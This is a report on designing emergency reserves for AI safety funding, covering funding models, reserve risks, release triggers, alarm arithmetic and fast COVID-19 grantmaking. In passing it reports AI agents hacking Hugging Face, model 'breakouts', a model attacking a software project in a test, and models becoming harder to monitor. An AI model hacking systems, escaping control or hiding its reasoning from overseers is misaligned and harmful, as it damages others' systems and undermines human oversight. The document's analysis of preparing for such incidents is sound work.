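Money held in reserve could pay for research today. In a 2022 model for calculating the right balance between spending and saving, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. Extra spending in any one year brings diminishing returns, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The funder aims to be as prepared as possible by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning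 AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Nobody knows the date, so the model weights each possible date by its probability.

The model also allows for a "fire alarm". Shortly before AGI arrives, the funder learns that it is close and can spend whatever remains on last-minute work. The alarm is the main reason to hold money back, apart from investment returns.

The model's builders concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated the actual rate at 3% or less. The 35% figure assumed that AGI would probably arrive by about 2030 and that safety would be hard to achieve. An intermediate case gave about 12%. In most cases, the best schedule was 5% to 15% better than spending only the investment returns. These headline results don't cover the views of anyone who now expects AGI before 2030.

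The economist Philip Trammell, who reviewed the model, thought it was broadly on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will react. For example, a small donor has less reason to hold a reserve if a large foundation is sure to pay for emergencies. If every funder reasons this way, nobody will hold a reserve. Trammell pointed out that these interactions turn the problem into a game that soon becomes too complicated to solve.

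Trammell also found a mistake in how the model valued money spent after the alarm. The answer depended on whether the user entered sums in dollars or in millions of dollars. This can happen when the returns to spending before and after the alarm follow different exponents. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, a grant of $1 million gives 1 under both formulas when measured in millions, but 1,000 and 63 when measured in dollars. He judged the model's numbers unreliable for this and other reasons. One of the model's builders replied that the error did not affect the headline results, which had assumed no spending after the alarm. Because of that assumption, the headline rates are of very little use for deciding how much to keep for an emergency.

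The builder proposed using the same exponent for both periods, with a multiplier *k* for how much more or less useful money is after the alarm. A simplified version shows what the choice depends on. Let the value of spending grow with its square root, and let *p* be the chance that the alarm comes early enough for the money to help. The best share to hold back is then

*share held = (p × k)² ÷ (1 + (p × k)²)*

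If late money is as useful as early money and there is an even chance of a usable alarm, the funder should hold back 20%. The share drops to 6% if late money is only half as useful, and rises to 50% if knowing what to work on makes late money twice as useful. Reasonable people could defend any of these assumptions, so the formula mainly helps funders see where they disagree.

Some writers argued in 2026 that donors should give much faster. They expected a great deal of money to come from AI wealth, but slowly, and thought a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not. Researchers need time to train, and new organisations need years to earn officials' trust. Early donors can also create the organisations that large foundations will later expand. Some opportunities disappear altogether, and the writers gave the US midterm elections, which have now passed, as an example.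 They also complained that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from existing funders.

The argument comes from the field that would receive the money, and its estimates of the benefit are rough. But the Hugging Face breach supports part of it. Redwood Research could help investigate because it already had staff and money. An emergency grant could not have built such a team in a few days, so a reserve is of limited use without existing teams to spend it.

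Deciding whether to hold a reserve is easier for ordinary shocks than for the fire alarm. A $40 million reserve for ordinary shocks is about 2% of the roughly $1.85 billion that AI safety funders may give in 2026, and even a donor who wants to spend as fast as possible could set aside that share. Holding back a fifth of all capital for the last months before AGI is a much larger bet, and the case for it depends on an alarm that may never come or may come too late.

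### Neglect and raiding

Emergency funds tend to run down because donors give more readily after a disaster than before one. WHO's emergency fund paid out nearly $30 million in 2025 and received $10.6 million, about a third of what it spent. WHO's *Contributions* notes that unspent money goes back into the fund, which helps a little. In the first half of 2026, contributions and pledges passed $17 million while WHO released just over $10 million, but the fund's balance was still "critically low", according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026).

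CERF has the same difficulty on a larger scale. At its pledging event in December 2025, 40 donors promised just over $300 million for 2026, down from $351 million a year earlier (CERF, 2025). Global humanitarian funding had fallen by nearly 50% since 2022 (CERF, *Recommendations and Conclusions*, 2025). The Red Cross fund missed its 2025 target mainly because the United States cut its support, though France and Germany also gave less. Having many donors doesn't protect a fund if they all cut their budgets at once.

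A reserve can also be spent on problems that aren't emergencies. A third of what CERF has allocated since 2006, about $3.3 billion, went to severely underfunded crises. The UN released another $160 million for 12 of them on 2 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026). These grants are part of CERF's mandate and meet a real need, but an AI safety reserve would receive similar requests from good organisations whose ordinary grants had run out. If it accepted them all, it would have nothing left for a shock. CERF's separate windows are a sensible precaution, provided each has its own budget.

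Politicians can raid a public reserve to pay for something more popular. The money for Zika came largely from funds that Congress had provided for Ebola, which may have been the right decision, but it left less for the next Ebola outbreak. A private foundation has no legislature, but its board may do the same thing. With an average of two shocks a year, about one year in seven will have none, and at the end of such a year $40 million of unspent money will look like a lot of unfunded research. The board would do well to decide in advance that a quiet year is not a reason to shrink the reserve, and to require a written explanation and a refill date whenever staff use it for anything other than a shock.

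### Reserves that shrink when people need them

The FTX Future Fund lost its money in a few days in November 2022. It had launched that February with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, much of it to reduce risks from AI. The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and other senior people at FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in early November, FTX could not pay them. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

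Some recipients had already hired people because of those promises. The bankruptcy estate demanded that others return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications from people who had lost their funding, and so acted as an unplanned emergency reserve.

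The Future Fund was fast and ambitious, but it was in effect a promise of money from one fortune. A contract would not have protected it once that fortune was gone. Only cash held in a separate legal entity, outside the donor's control, could have protected future grants. Even that might not have been enough, because courts can sometimes recover gifts a donor made before going bankrupt.

AI safety funders now run a similar risk with AI company shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI, Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and many Anthropic employees plan to give away part of their shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list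 their shares.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, so shares bought for $40 million at the offer would have been worth about $58 million. Employees of newly listed companies also usually have to wait months before they can sell.

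Such wealth creates conflicts of interest, but even a donor without them would face the risk of a falling share price. If an AI system causes serious harm, investors may expect lawsuits and stricter rules, and the shares may fall just as researchers need money to investigate. Traders call this wrong-way risk. Suppose a $40 million reserve consists of AI company shares and an incident halves their price. The reserve now covers two shocks instead of four, and in the example above, the chance that a year's needs exceed it rises from 5% to 32%. A capability surprise could instead raise the price, since investors may welcome a model that is far better than expected, even if its new abilities are dangerous.

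The funder can avoid the risk of falling share prices at little cost by selling the shares when it sets up the reserve and keeping the proceeds in cash or short-term government bonds. If the shares would otherwise have earned five percentage points more a year, this costs about $2 million a year on a $40 million reserve. Donors who prefer callable pledges could promise a fixed sum in dollars and keep enough cash to pay it, since a promise of shares would leave the fund exposed to a fall in their price. These measures would not protect the field's ordinary grants, which would still fall with the market, and many established teams could then ask the reserve for help at once.

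## Deciding when to release the money

Staff need permission to spend a cash reserve, and the condition that gives it is called the trigger. A hard trigger is a measured threshold, such as a river rising above a set level. A soft trigger is a judgement by named people, such as the UN official who approves grants from CERF.

A hard trigger sets the conditions for releasing money in advance. CERF could pay so quickly for the Bangladesh floods because it had already agreed which warnings would count. Nobody had to persuade a committee that day, and no official could hold the money back. But the designers of a hard trigger have to describe the emergency before it happens. They can do this for floods because rivers have gauges and long records. For an event that has never happened, they may choose a threshold that fails to release the money in a real emergency or releases it for something harmless.

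A soft trigger can cover events that nobody foresaw, but it depends on people to decide when to release the money. They may disagree, be away, or fear blame for a false alarm. They may also release money just because an event is in the news.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had both types of trigger, and some outbreaks tested both. The bank launched it in 2016, after the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa, to help the poorest countries fight outbreaks. A steering body could release money from a "cash window" at its discretion. A separate insurance window offered up to $425 million and had hard triggers.

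Most of the insurance came from pandemic bonds. Investors lent the bank $320 million in July 2017. If an outbreak met the conditions, some or all of their money would go to the affected countries. Otherwise they would get it back after three years. Reinsurers provided the other $105 million through similar contracts. The investors were well paid for the risk. Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, reports interest of 6.9 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the safer bonds and 11.5 on the riskier ones.

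The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus payout:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- the rolling total of cases had reached 250
- at least 250 people had died in the bank's client countries
- more than one country had 20 or more deaths
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases
- cases in client countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR Worldwide, an independent firm

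The 12-week rule alone prevented any payment before late March 2020, counting from the end of December 2019, when WHO learned of the first cases. The growth condition added to the delay because AIR calculated each week's growth using data from that week and the next, and reported three days later. Growth first met the condition on 31 March, but AIR's report is dated 16 April. By then, almost 150,000 people had died, and more than five weeks had passed since WHO declared a pandemic.

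The steering body divided the money among 64 countries on 27 April. Countries then waited until mid-May for payments, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), and the last of the money arrived in September. The World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020) reports 4,653 cases in the poorest countries when the outbreak met the conditions for payment, and 35,195 by 24 April.

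The payout was $195.84 million, the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus. It consisted of all $150 million of the riskier layer and a sixth of the $275 million safer layer. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the payout was $1.83 for each dollar of premium. It exceeded the premiums only because a pandemic began in the last year of the three-year policy.

The insurance also paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. The bonds paid out only if at least 20 people died in each of two countries, and the virus did not spread far enough. The steering body instead released $50 million from the cash window for this outbreak and $11.4 million for a smaller one just before it. Those payments arrived within days of approval.

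Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the bonds "a dumb idea". Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, wrote that their design "waits for people to die". She argued that the bank had to set late and complicated conditions to make a payout unlikely. She added that the bank already had billions in emergency money that it could spend without paying investors. The bonds' defenders mostly thought the bank should have improved them and tried again. Ivo Menzinger of the reinsurer Swiss Re said that arranging money in advance under fixed rules was still a sound idea. Andrew Baker, a lawyer, thought the bonds would have disappointed fewer people if the bank had sold them as a source of longer-term funding. The bank did not renew them.

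The most useful explanation for an AI safety funder is Jonas's, that the conditions were strict because investors lost money if an outbreak met them. A foundation that spends its own cash has no such investors, so it can choose an earlier, simpler threshold. A funder that relies on callable pledges or insurance should expect the donors or insurers to ask for strict conditions.

### Signals available for AI

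A narrow definition has already failed in AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack was serious enough for California to sue OpenAI over it in November (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), but a fund that used the law's definition as its only trigger would have released no money.

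OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes wider incident reporting, but these recommendations are not yet law.

A funder could watch for six signals:

| Signal | Speed | Public? | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says a model has crossed a threshold in its safety policy | Usually around release | The conclusion, but rarely all the evidence | Moderate: the company judges its own model |
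| Company discloses an incident | Days, if it chooses to | Yes | High that something happened, lower on the details |
| Evaluator publishes a finding | Weeks to months | Yes, often with redactions | Probably the best, but depends on access |
| Incident report under SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No, only a yearly summary | Fairly high, within a narrow definition |
| Incident report under New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | The state receives it first | Untested |
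| Forecast changes sharply | Any time | Usually | Low for any single event |

Capability thresholds look like ready-made hard triggers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which developers promise particular safety measures if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. One Chinese framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define at least one level that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models might pass the highest one. A funder could use that estimate to prepare, and could release a small first grant when a model crosses a yellow line.

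Companies must still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and this can take a lot of judgement. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A funder that had treated the threshold as a measurement would have misread this announcement, which was about the future.

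Governments don't offer a better threshold to copy, so a funder will have to write its own. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident, in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous AI system, should start an emergency response. It also found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checks by outsiders. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

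Outside evaluators are more independent but slower. The UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026, about three months after the test it describes, in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. Evaluators are also the most likely to notice when a safety method is gradually failing. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Overseers had relied on reading that reasoning.

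Legal deadlines for incident reports help governments, but funders may learn of an incident much later. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A report to the office gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, but the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. If it reviews a report just after publishing one summary, a funder may wait almost a year for the next, and even then may not learn which company was involved.

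Other deadlines are shorter. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the EU code allows two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Officials will also need time to sort the reports, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists among the choices California still has to make. A funder would do better to ask the main developers to tell it about incidents directly, under a confidentiality agreement signed in advance.

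Forecasts can change before anything goes wrong, so they are useful for deciding how large a reserve to hold, but they are weaker evidence that a particular event needs money this week. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its own assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. A funder would need to check how much evidence the two shared before counting them as separate warnings.

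### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a serious shock happens in 5% of months, or about once every 20 months. A signal detects 90% of real shocks but also goes off in 10% of months without one. Over 1,000 months, there are 50 real shocks, and the signal detects 45 of them. It also goes off in 95 of the other 950 months. So:

*chance that one alarm is real = 45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 32%*

Two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the signal sounds accurate, because months without a shock are so much more common. Now add a second signal that is equally accurate and independent of the first. It will confirm 90% of the 45 real alarms and 10% of the 95 false ones:

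*chance that two alarms are real = 40.5 ÷ (40.5 + 9.5) = 81%*

If the second signal stays silent, the chance drops back to 5%, where it started.

The result depends heavily on how common shocks are. The earlier reserve example assumed two shocks a year, or roughly one month in six. At that rate, a single alarm is right 64% of the time.

To decide how much to release, a funder can compare the cost of a grant with its value if the shock is real. If there is a 32% chance that the shock is real, the grant must be worth at least 3.1 times its cost in that case. If the chance is 81%, 1.2 times is enough. A small grant to check whether the shock is real might well be worth 3.1 times its cost, since its result would also show how to spend the larger sum, but a $10 million research programme probably would not be.

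The table applies this to a shock that needs $10 million. Over ten years there are six shocks on average.

| Rule | Total released | Spent on false alarms | Shocks with a team funded at the first alarm | Shocks funded in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million on one signal | $168 million | $114 million | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| $10 million on two signals | $60 million | $11 million | 0 | 4.9 |
| $0.5 million on one, $9.5 million more on two | $65 million | $17 million | 5.4 | 4.9 |

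The tiered rule costs about $540,000 a year more than waiting for two signals, but a team starts work at the first alarm in nine out of ten real shocks. The funder can also use the first grant to get its second signal, by paying an independent team to try to reproduce the original finding.

The weak point is that the two signals may not be independent. Two newspapers that report the same company statement count as one signal, and so do two evaluators who rely on the same data from a developer. If the second signal repeats half of the first one's false alarms instead of a tenth, two alarms mean a real shock only 46% of the time, which is a poor basis for releasing $9.5 million. Staff should therefore check where each warning came from before they count it.

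Nobody has measured the accuracy of any of these AI signals, so the 90% and 10% are illustrative. The tiered rule leaves about one real shock in five without full funding, because at least one signal misses it. The funder can reduce that share by letting named people release the second sum without a second signal, provided they write down their reasons.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

Sometimes the people who know most about a risk can't say what they know. On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice the same day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and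 OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies withheld the algorithms' names and restricted access to the research.

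A funder had good reason to believe the weaknesses were real. Two companies had found them separately, and both brought forward their move to newer encryption standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is more work than companies are likely to take on for a false alarm. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed the discovery, but US officials had briefed the agency, so its confirmation was only partly independent.

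The funder lacked the details to choose research projects. It could still pay for work that would be useful no matter which algorithms were weak, such as moving widely used free software to the newer standards, which the companies said were unaffected. A grant to study the weaknesses themselves would be much riskier, since a successful team might rediscover the attack that the companies were trying to withhold.

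In other cases an outside reviewer has seen the evidence but can't share it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. A funder that trusts METR can use the conclusion as a signal but can't check the reasoning.

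Redactions can also make a situation look safer than it is. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A funder who saw only the published examples would have underrated the need for research on monitoring.

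The best preparation is probably to appoint two trusted readers and have them sign confidentiality agreements before any emergency. They need to tell the funder only whether the finding is real, what sort of research it calls for, and how soon. Private readers may still lack the security clearance to see government secrets.

If no reader can see the evidence, the funder should trust the alarm less. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30% because the people making the claim have something to gain from it. Only 14% of alarms would then be real shocks, so a grant would have to be worth more than seven times its cost if the shock is real. Very little except a cheap check would qualify. The funder should also write down its reasons, seal them and set a date for opening them, so that others can judge the decision.

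### Declaring a trigger, and ending it

The pandemic facility gave votes to its three donor countries, Australia, Germany and Japan, while WHO and the World Bank were non-voting members of the steering body. An AI safety fund could instead let people who understand the evidence decide, within limits donors set in advance. Three people would be enough: a member of the funder's staff with authority to spend, a technical specialist, and someone who has handled security incidents. Anyone with a financial interest in the company concerned should take no part in the decision.

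Any one of the three should be able to release the first, small sum, and any two should be able to release the rest. If each has an 80% chance of being reachable on a given day, at least one is reachable 99% of the time and at least two 90% of the time. All three are reachable only 51% of the time, so requiring all of them to agree would be a mistake.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for stopping AI systems that have escaped human control. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange, which people can quickly reset. Against an AI system that is deliberately resisting, it recommends steps that people authorise and escalate one by one. The case for automation also applies to money, because a mistaken $500,000 grant does little damage. A funder could therefore let a hard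 trigger release the first sum and leave the second to the panel. Other events on a published list, such as a company's disclosure of a breakout, could oblige the panel to decide within two days and record its answer. An alarm would then be less likely to go unanswered simply because nobody called a meeting.

The panel also needs a way to end the emergency, or the fast route will gradually become the normal one. In the United States, a public health emergency declaration lapses after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it. An AI safety fund could use the same rule and require new written reasons for each renewal. If the first grant shows that the alarm was false, the panel should end the emergency at once.

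If the shock is real, the panel should not end the emergency too early. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that made containment necessary. Research teams can likewise lose their funding too early. If an ordinary grant takes 36 weeks, a team that needs to continue should apply for one as soon as it starts its emergency work. A 90-day emergency grant renewed twice would last nearly 39 weeks, just long enough to cover the wait. Ending the emergency should stop new awards through the fast route but not affect existing grants.

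The panel should record every alarm, including those it ignored, because otherwise it will never find out how many real shocks it missed. In the example, alarms come fewer than twice a year, so it will take years to learn how often each signal is wrong.

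## Choosing projects in days: what funders did during COVID-19

Once a panel has released the money, someone has to choose the projects. In 2020, funders in many countries had to do this at the same time for the same emergency, so their methods are unusually easy to compare. Some let their own staff decide, while others kept external peer review and asked everyone to work faster. One group of private donors set up a new programme in about ten days.

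### Fast Grants

The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, came up with Fast Grants during a five-minute call in March 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). They had learned that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their existing grants to COVID-19 research.

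Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* promised decisions within 48 hours for its first call, which opened on 7 April. The application took less than 30 minutes. Applicants had to run their own research group at an academic institution and already be working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers favoured cheap projects that would produce results quickly. Grantees had to post their papers publicly before journal review and send a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph.

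The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021) reports that they received 4,000 serious ones within a week. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, scored them using software the team had written. At least three people reviewed every winning application, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* puts the first round at 127 awards worth about $21 million, so roughly one applicant in thirty succeeded. By January 2022 the programme had paid out more than $50 million to over 260 projects.

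The reviewers cannot have spent long on most applications. Each worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, for a total of 400 to 800. That averages four to eight minutes for each of the more than 6,000 applications that eventually arrived. The winners surely got more, so many of the others got less. The founders doubted that extra time would have changed many decisions, but for their second call, in July 2020, they dropped the 48-hour promise and allowed 14 days. By then the obvious projects were under way, and reviewers needed to look more closely at early results.

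Even in the first round, some applicants waited longer than 48 hours. The researcher on a Canadian study of COVID-19 in children and families applied on 6 April, got a decision on 16 April and had the money on 20 April (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). Two weeks from application to payment is still much faster than almost any other science funder manages.

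The programme could also start quickly because it ran inside the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University that already had a system for making quick grants in other fields. Four part-time staff were enough to run it, and Mercatus charged less than 3% for overheads. A new AI safety fund could copy the application form and the review method in an afternoon, but it would probably need a host like this to pay anyone within a week.

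### What Fast Grants achieved

The best-known success is SalivaDirect, a saliva test from Yale University that did not need scarce swabs or trained staff to take samples. US regulators authorised it in August 2020. Fast Grants also paid laboratories to track new variants, which the founders say helped raise US surveillance sequencing about sixfold around the start of 2021. The largest grant went to the TOGETHER trial, which tested several existing drugs at once. Its researchers reported in October 2021 that the cheap antidepressant fluvoxamine cut hospital admissions by up to 30%.

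Other projects were disappointing. The founders paid for a number of drug trials in the United States, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. A Canadian team used its grant to turn cancer-fighting viruses into a COVID-19 vaccine, and published good results in mice and monkeys in December 2021, a year after regulators had authorised other vaccines. That was too late for an emergency project, but the team's leader thought the money was well spent because the work also produced a tool for screening drugs and helped win a larger government grant.

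When the founders surveyed their recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. If these answers were accurate, nearly every grant made a difference.

There are good reasons to discount these answers. The people answering had received money from the people asking, and might have hoped for more. Nobody can be sure what they would have done without a grant, and a scientist who was turned down elsewhere in April might have found money in July. The founders of Fast Grants say it is quite possible that most recipients would have raised the money eventually. They estimate that some quite important work happened perhaps six months sooner because of the grants. They also say that the program did not change the timetable for vaccines, which mattered most.

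The survey also left out everyone the programme rejected. A better test would have compared applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out, to see how many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere and how much later they finished. The founders could have identified both groups from the reviewers' scores in their software. An AI safety fund could plan this comparison before its first call for applications, at very little cost.

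Scientists and philosophers have criticised the wider movement that Fast Grants inspired more than the programme's work in the pandemic. Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that it was a successful emergency measure. They argue that making it the standard way to fund science would seriously harm transparency and equity, and would probably not bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency. Details of the programme partly support their argument. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants* describes the 20 reviewers as anonymous, so an outsider could not check whether they had ties to the winners. The founders say they were not trying to optimise for fairness. They ignored the reputation of applicants' universities when scoring, yet a large share of the money went to people at the top 20 institutions.

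Other critics doubted the donors' judgement or wanted more evidence. David Peterson, a sociologist who studies scientific organisations, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that huge grants to individuals can be "deeply problematic". Some scientists he had talked to complained that tech donors often knew little about how different fields work. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experiments but said that people trying to improve science have mostly had good intentions "without good evidence" about what works. Nosek's point is harder to answer because, although Fast Grants showed that a funder can choose projects in days, nobody has yet measured how those projects compare with the ones a slower process would have picked.

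### Decisions by staff

Rapid Response Research (RAPID), one of NSF's two programmes with internal review, dates from 1990. It funds research on events that scientists must study at once, and staff had used it after Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2020, a researcher first asked a programme officer whether an idea was suitable, then sent a proposal of about five pages. The officers judged it themselves and could ask outside experts for help. Grants could last up to a year and were normally no more than $200,000, a limit that NSF has since raised to $300,000.

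The sources disagree about how many of these grants NSF made for COVID-19 and what they cost:

| Source | Period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's weekly update | to 14 May 2020 | 435 | $61.3 million | $141,000 |
| The Washington Times | to 12 May 2020 | 400 | $77.4 million | $194,000 |
| A 2022 comparison of seven national funders | to end of October 2020 | over 1,000 | $75 million | $75,000 |
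| IFP | 2020 | over 800 | $140 million | $175,000 |

The $75 million figure is probably a budget mistaken for total spending. Congress gave NSF that amount for COVID-19 grants in March 2020, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Science Foundation CARES Act Spending Plan* (2020). NSF also spent its regular funds, and its *COVID-19 Response Funding Update* (2020) includes both. If the average grant stayed at the $141,000 in that update, 1,000 grants would have cost $141 million, almost exactly the total that IFP found by searching grant titles and descriptions for pandemic terms. The best estimate is therefore 800 to 1,000 grants worth about $140 million.

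The two counts from May are harder to reconcile because they are two days apart. The Washington Times (2020) reports 400 grants, all but six of them RAPIDs. For the grants to average $194,000, nearly all of them would have had to reach the normal ceiling, so the lower total looks more plausible. The higher total may include money that NSF had promised but not yet awarded.

NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May 2020, four months before those of NIH, although NIH spent about ten times as much over the year. NSF's RAPID grants supported the first COVID-19 test that US regulators authorised and the Johns Hopkins University dashboard that much of the world used to follow the pandemic. They also covered some questions that larger funders neglected. NSF's *RAPID responders* mentions more than 30 projects on medical masks, from better materials to clearer advice on wearing them.

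The same approach worked for smaller grants elsewhere. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) offered up to €50,000 for collecting data that would soon disappear. It published the call on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday it had enough applications to spend its whole budget. Programme managers read each application as it arrived and approved it if it met minimum standards of relevance, urgency, expertise and feasibility. They made 34 awards worth €1.5 million. Because they didn't rank the applications, they didn't have to wait for the rest to arrive. However, a proposal that arrived on Wednesday was too late, even if it was much better than those already approved.

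Staff can judge proposals quickly only in fields they understand. Canada's National Research Council used internal reviewers for some of its awards, which it could do because it runs 14 research centres with their own scientists. NSF's officers also specialise in the fields they fund. An AI safety funder with three grantmakers would not have that range of expertise. It could keep a short list of specialists to call, as NSF's officers may do, without sending every proposal out for review.

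### Nominations from universities

The Vienna Science and Technology Fund, a small private foundation, had the applicants' own institutions do the first round of selection. In late March 2020, a few days after Austria's first lockdown began, the fund's director phoned the heads of the city's universities and research institutes to ask whether a very fast call for proposals would be feasible. The fund then invited each institution to put forward one to three projects, depending on its size. *Evaluation of WWTF COVID-19 Rapid Response Call* (Warta, Dudenbostel and Pöschko, 2023) describes what happened next.

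The heads sent in five-line summaries by 24 March and full applications, each consisting of a form and three pages, by 27 March. Two members of a six-person jury scored each project over the weekend and the following days. They gave up to 30% of the marks for collecting highly relevant data, 30% for collecting data that nobody could collect later, 30% for being able to start at once and needing the fund's money to do so, and 10% for a link to Vienna. The board approved 24 of the 41 applications on 1 April, and the contracts took effect the same day. The whole process took ten days. The average grant was about €43,000, and none exceeded €50,000.

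The results look impressive for about €1 million. The projects led to 83 publications, and 23 of the 24 teams later won further funding. One project helped to expand a citywide programme of gargle tests, and several contributed to the traffic-light system that Austria used to show local risk. The criteria would work well for AI incidents, where a company may delete logs or withdraw a model before anyone has studied it.

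But the method depended on conditions that a funder can't count on. Institutions had to pay at least 35% of each project's cost and on average paid 68%, so the funding largely supplemented work they could already afford. Senior scientists led most of the chosen projects, and their records were used in place of peer review. Only five of the 24 leaders were women. Most of that imbalance arose before the jury met, because the institutions had put forward about 30 men and ten women.

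The evaluators commissioned by the fund heard no complaints, even from people whose projects the jury had rejected, but they did not talk to people whose ideas never reached the jury. Some universities had collected up to 50 ideas and submitted only a handful, so the researchers with most reason to object were probably not interviewed. The evaluators recommend this method only for an acute crisis and want the fund to keep its usual procedures the rest of the time.

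An AI safety funder could ask the heads of established research groups for nominations and have a shortlist in two days. But it would miss independent researchers and new groups unless it reserved some of the money for people without an institution to nominate them.

### Peer review at two speeds

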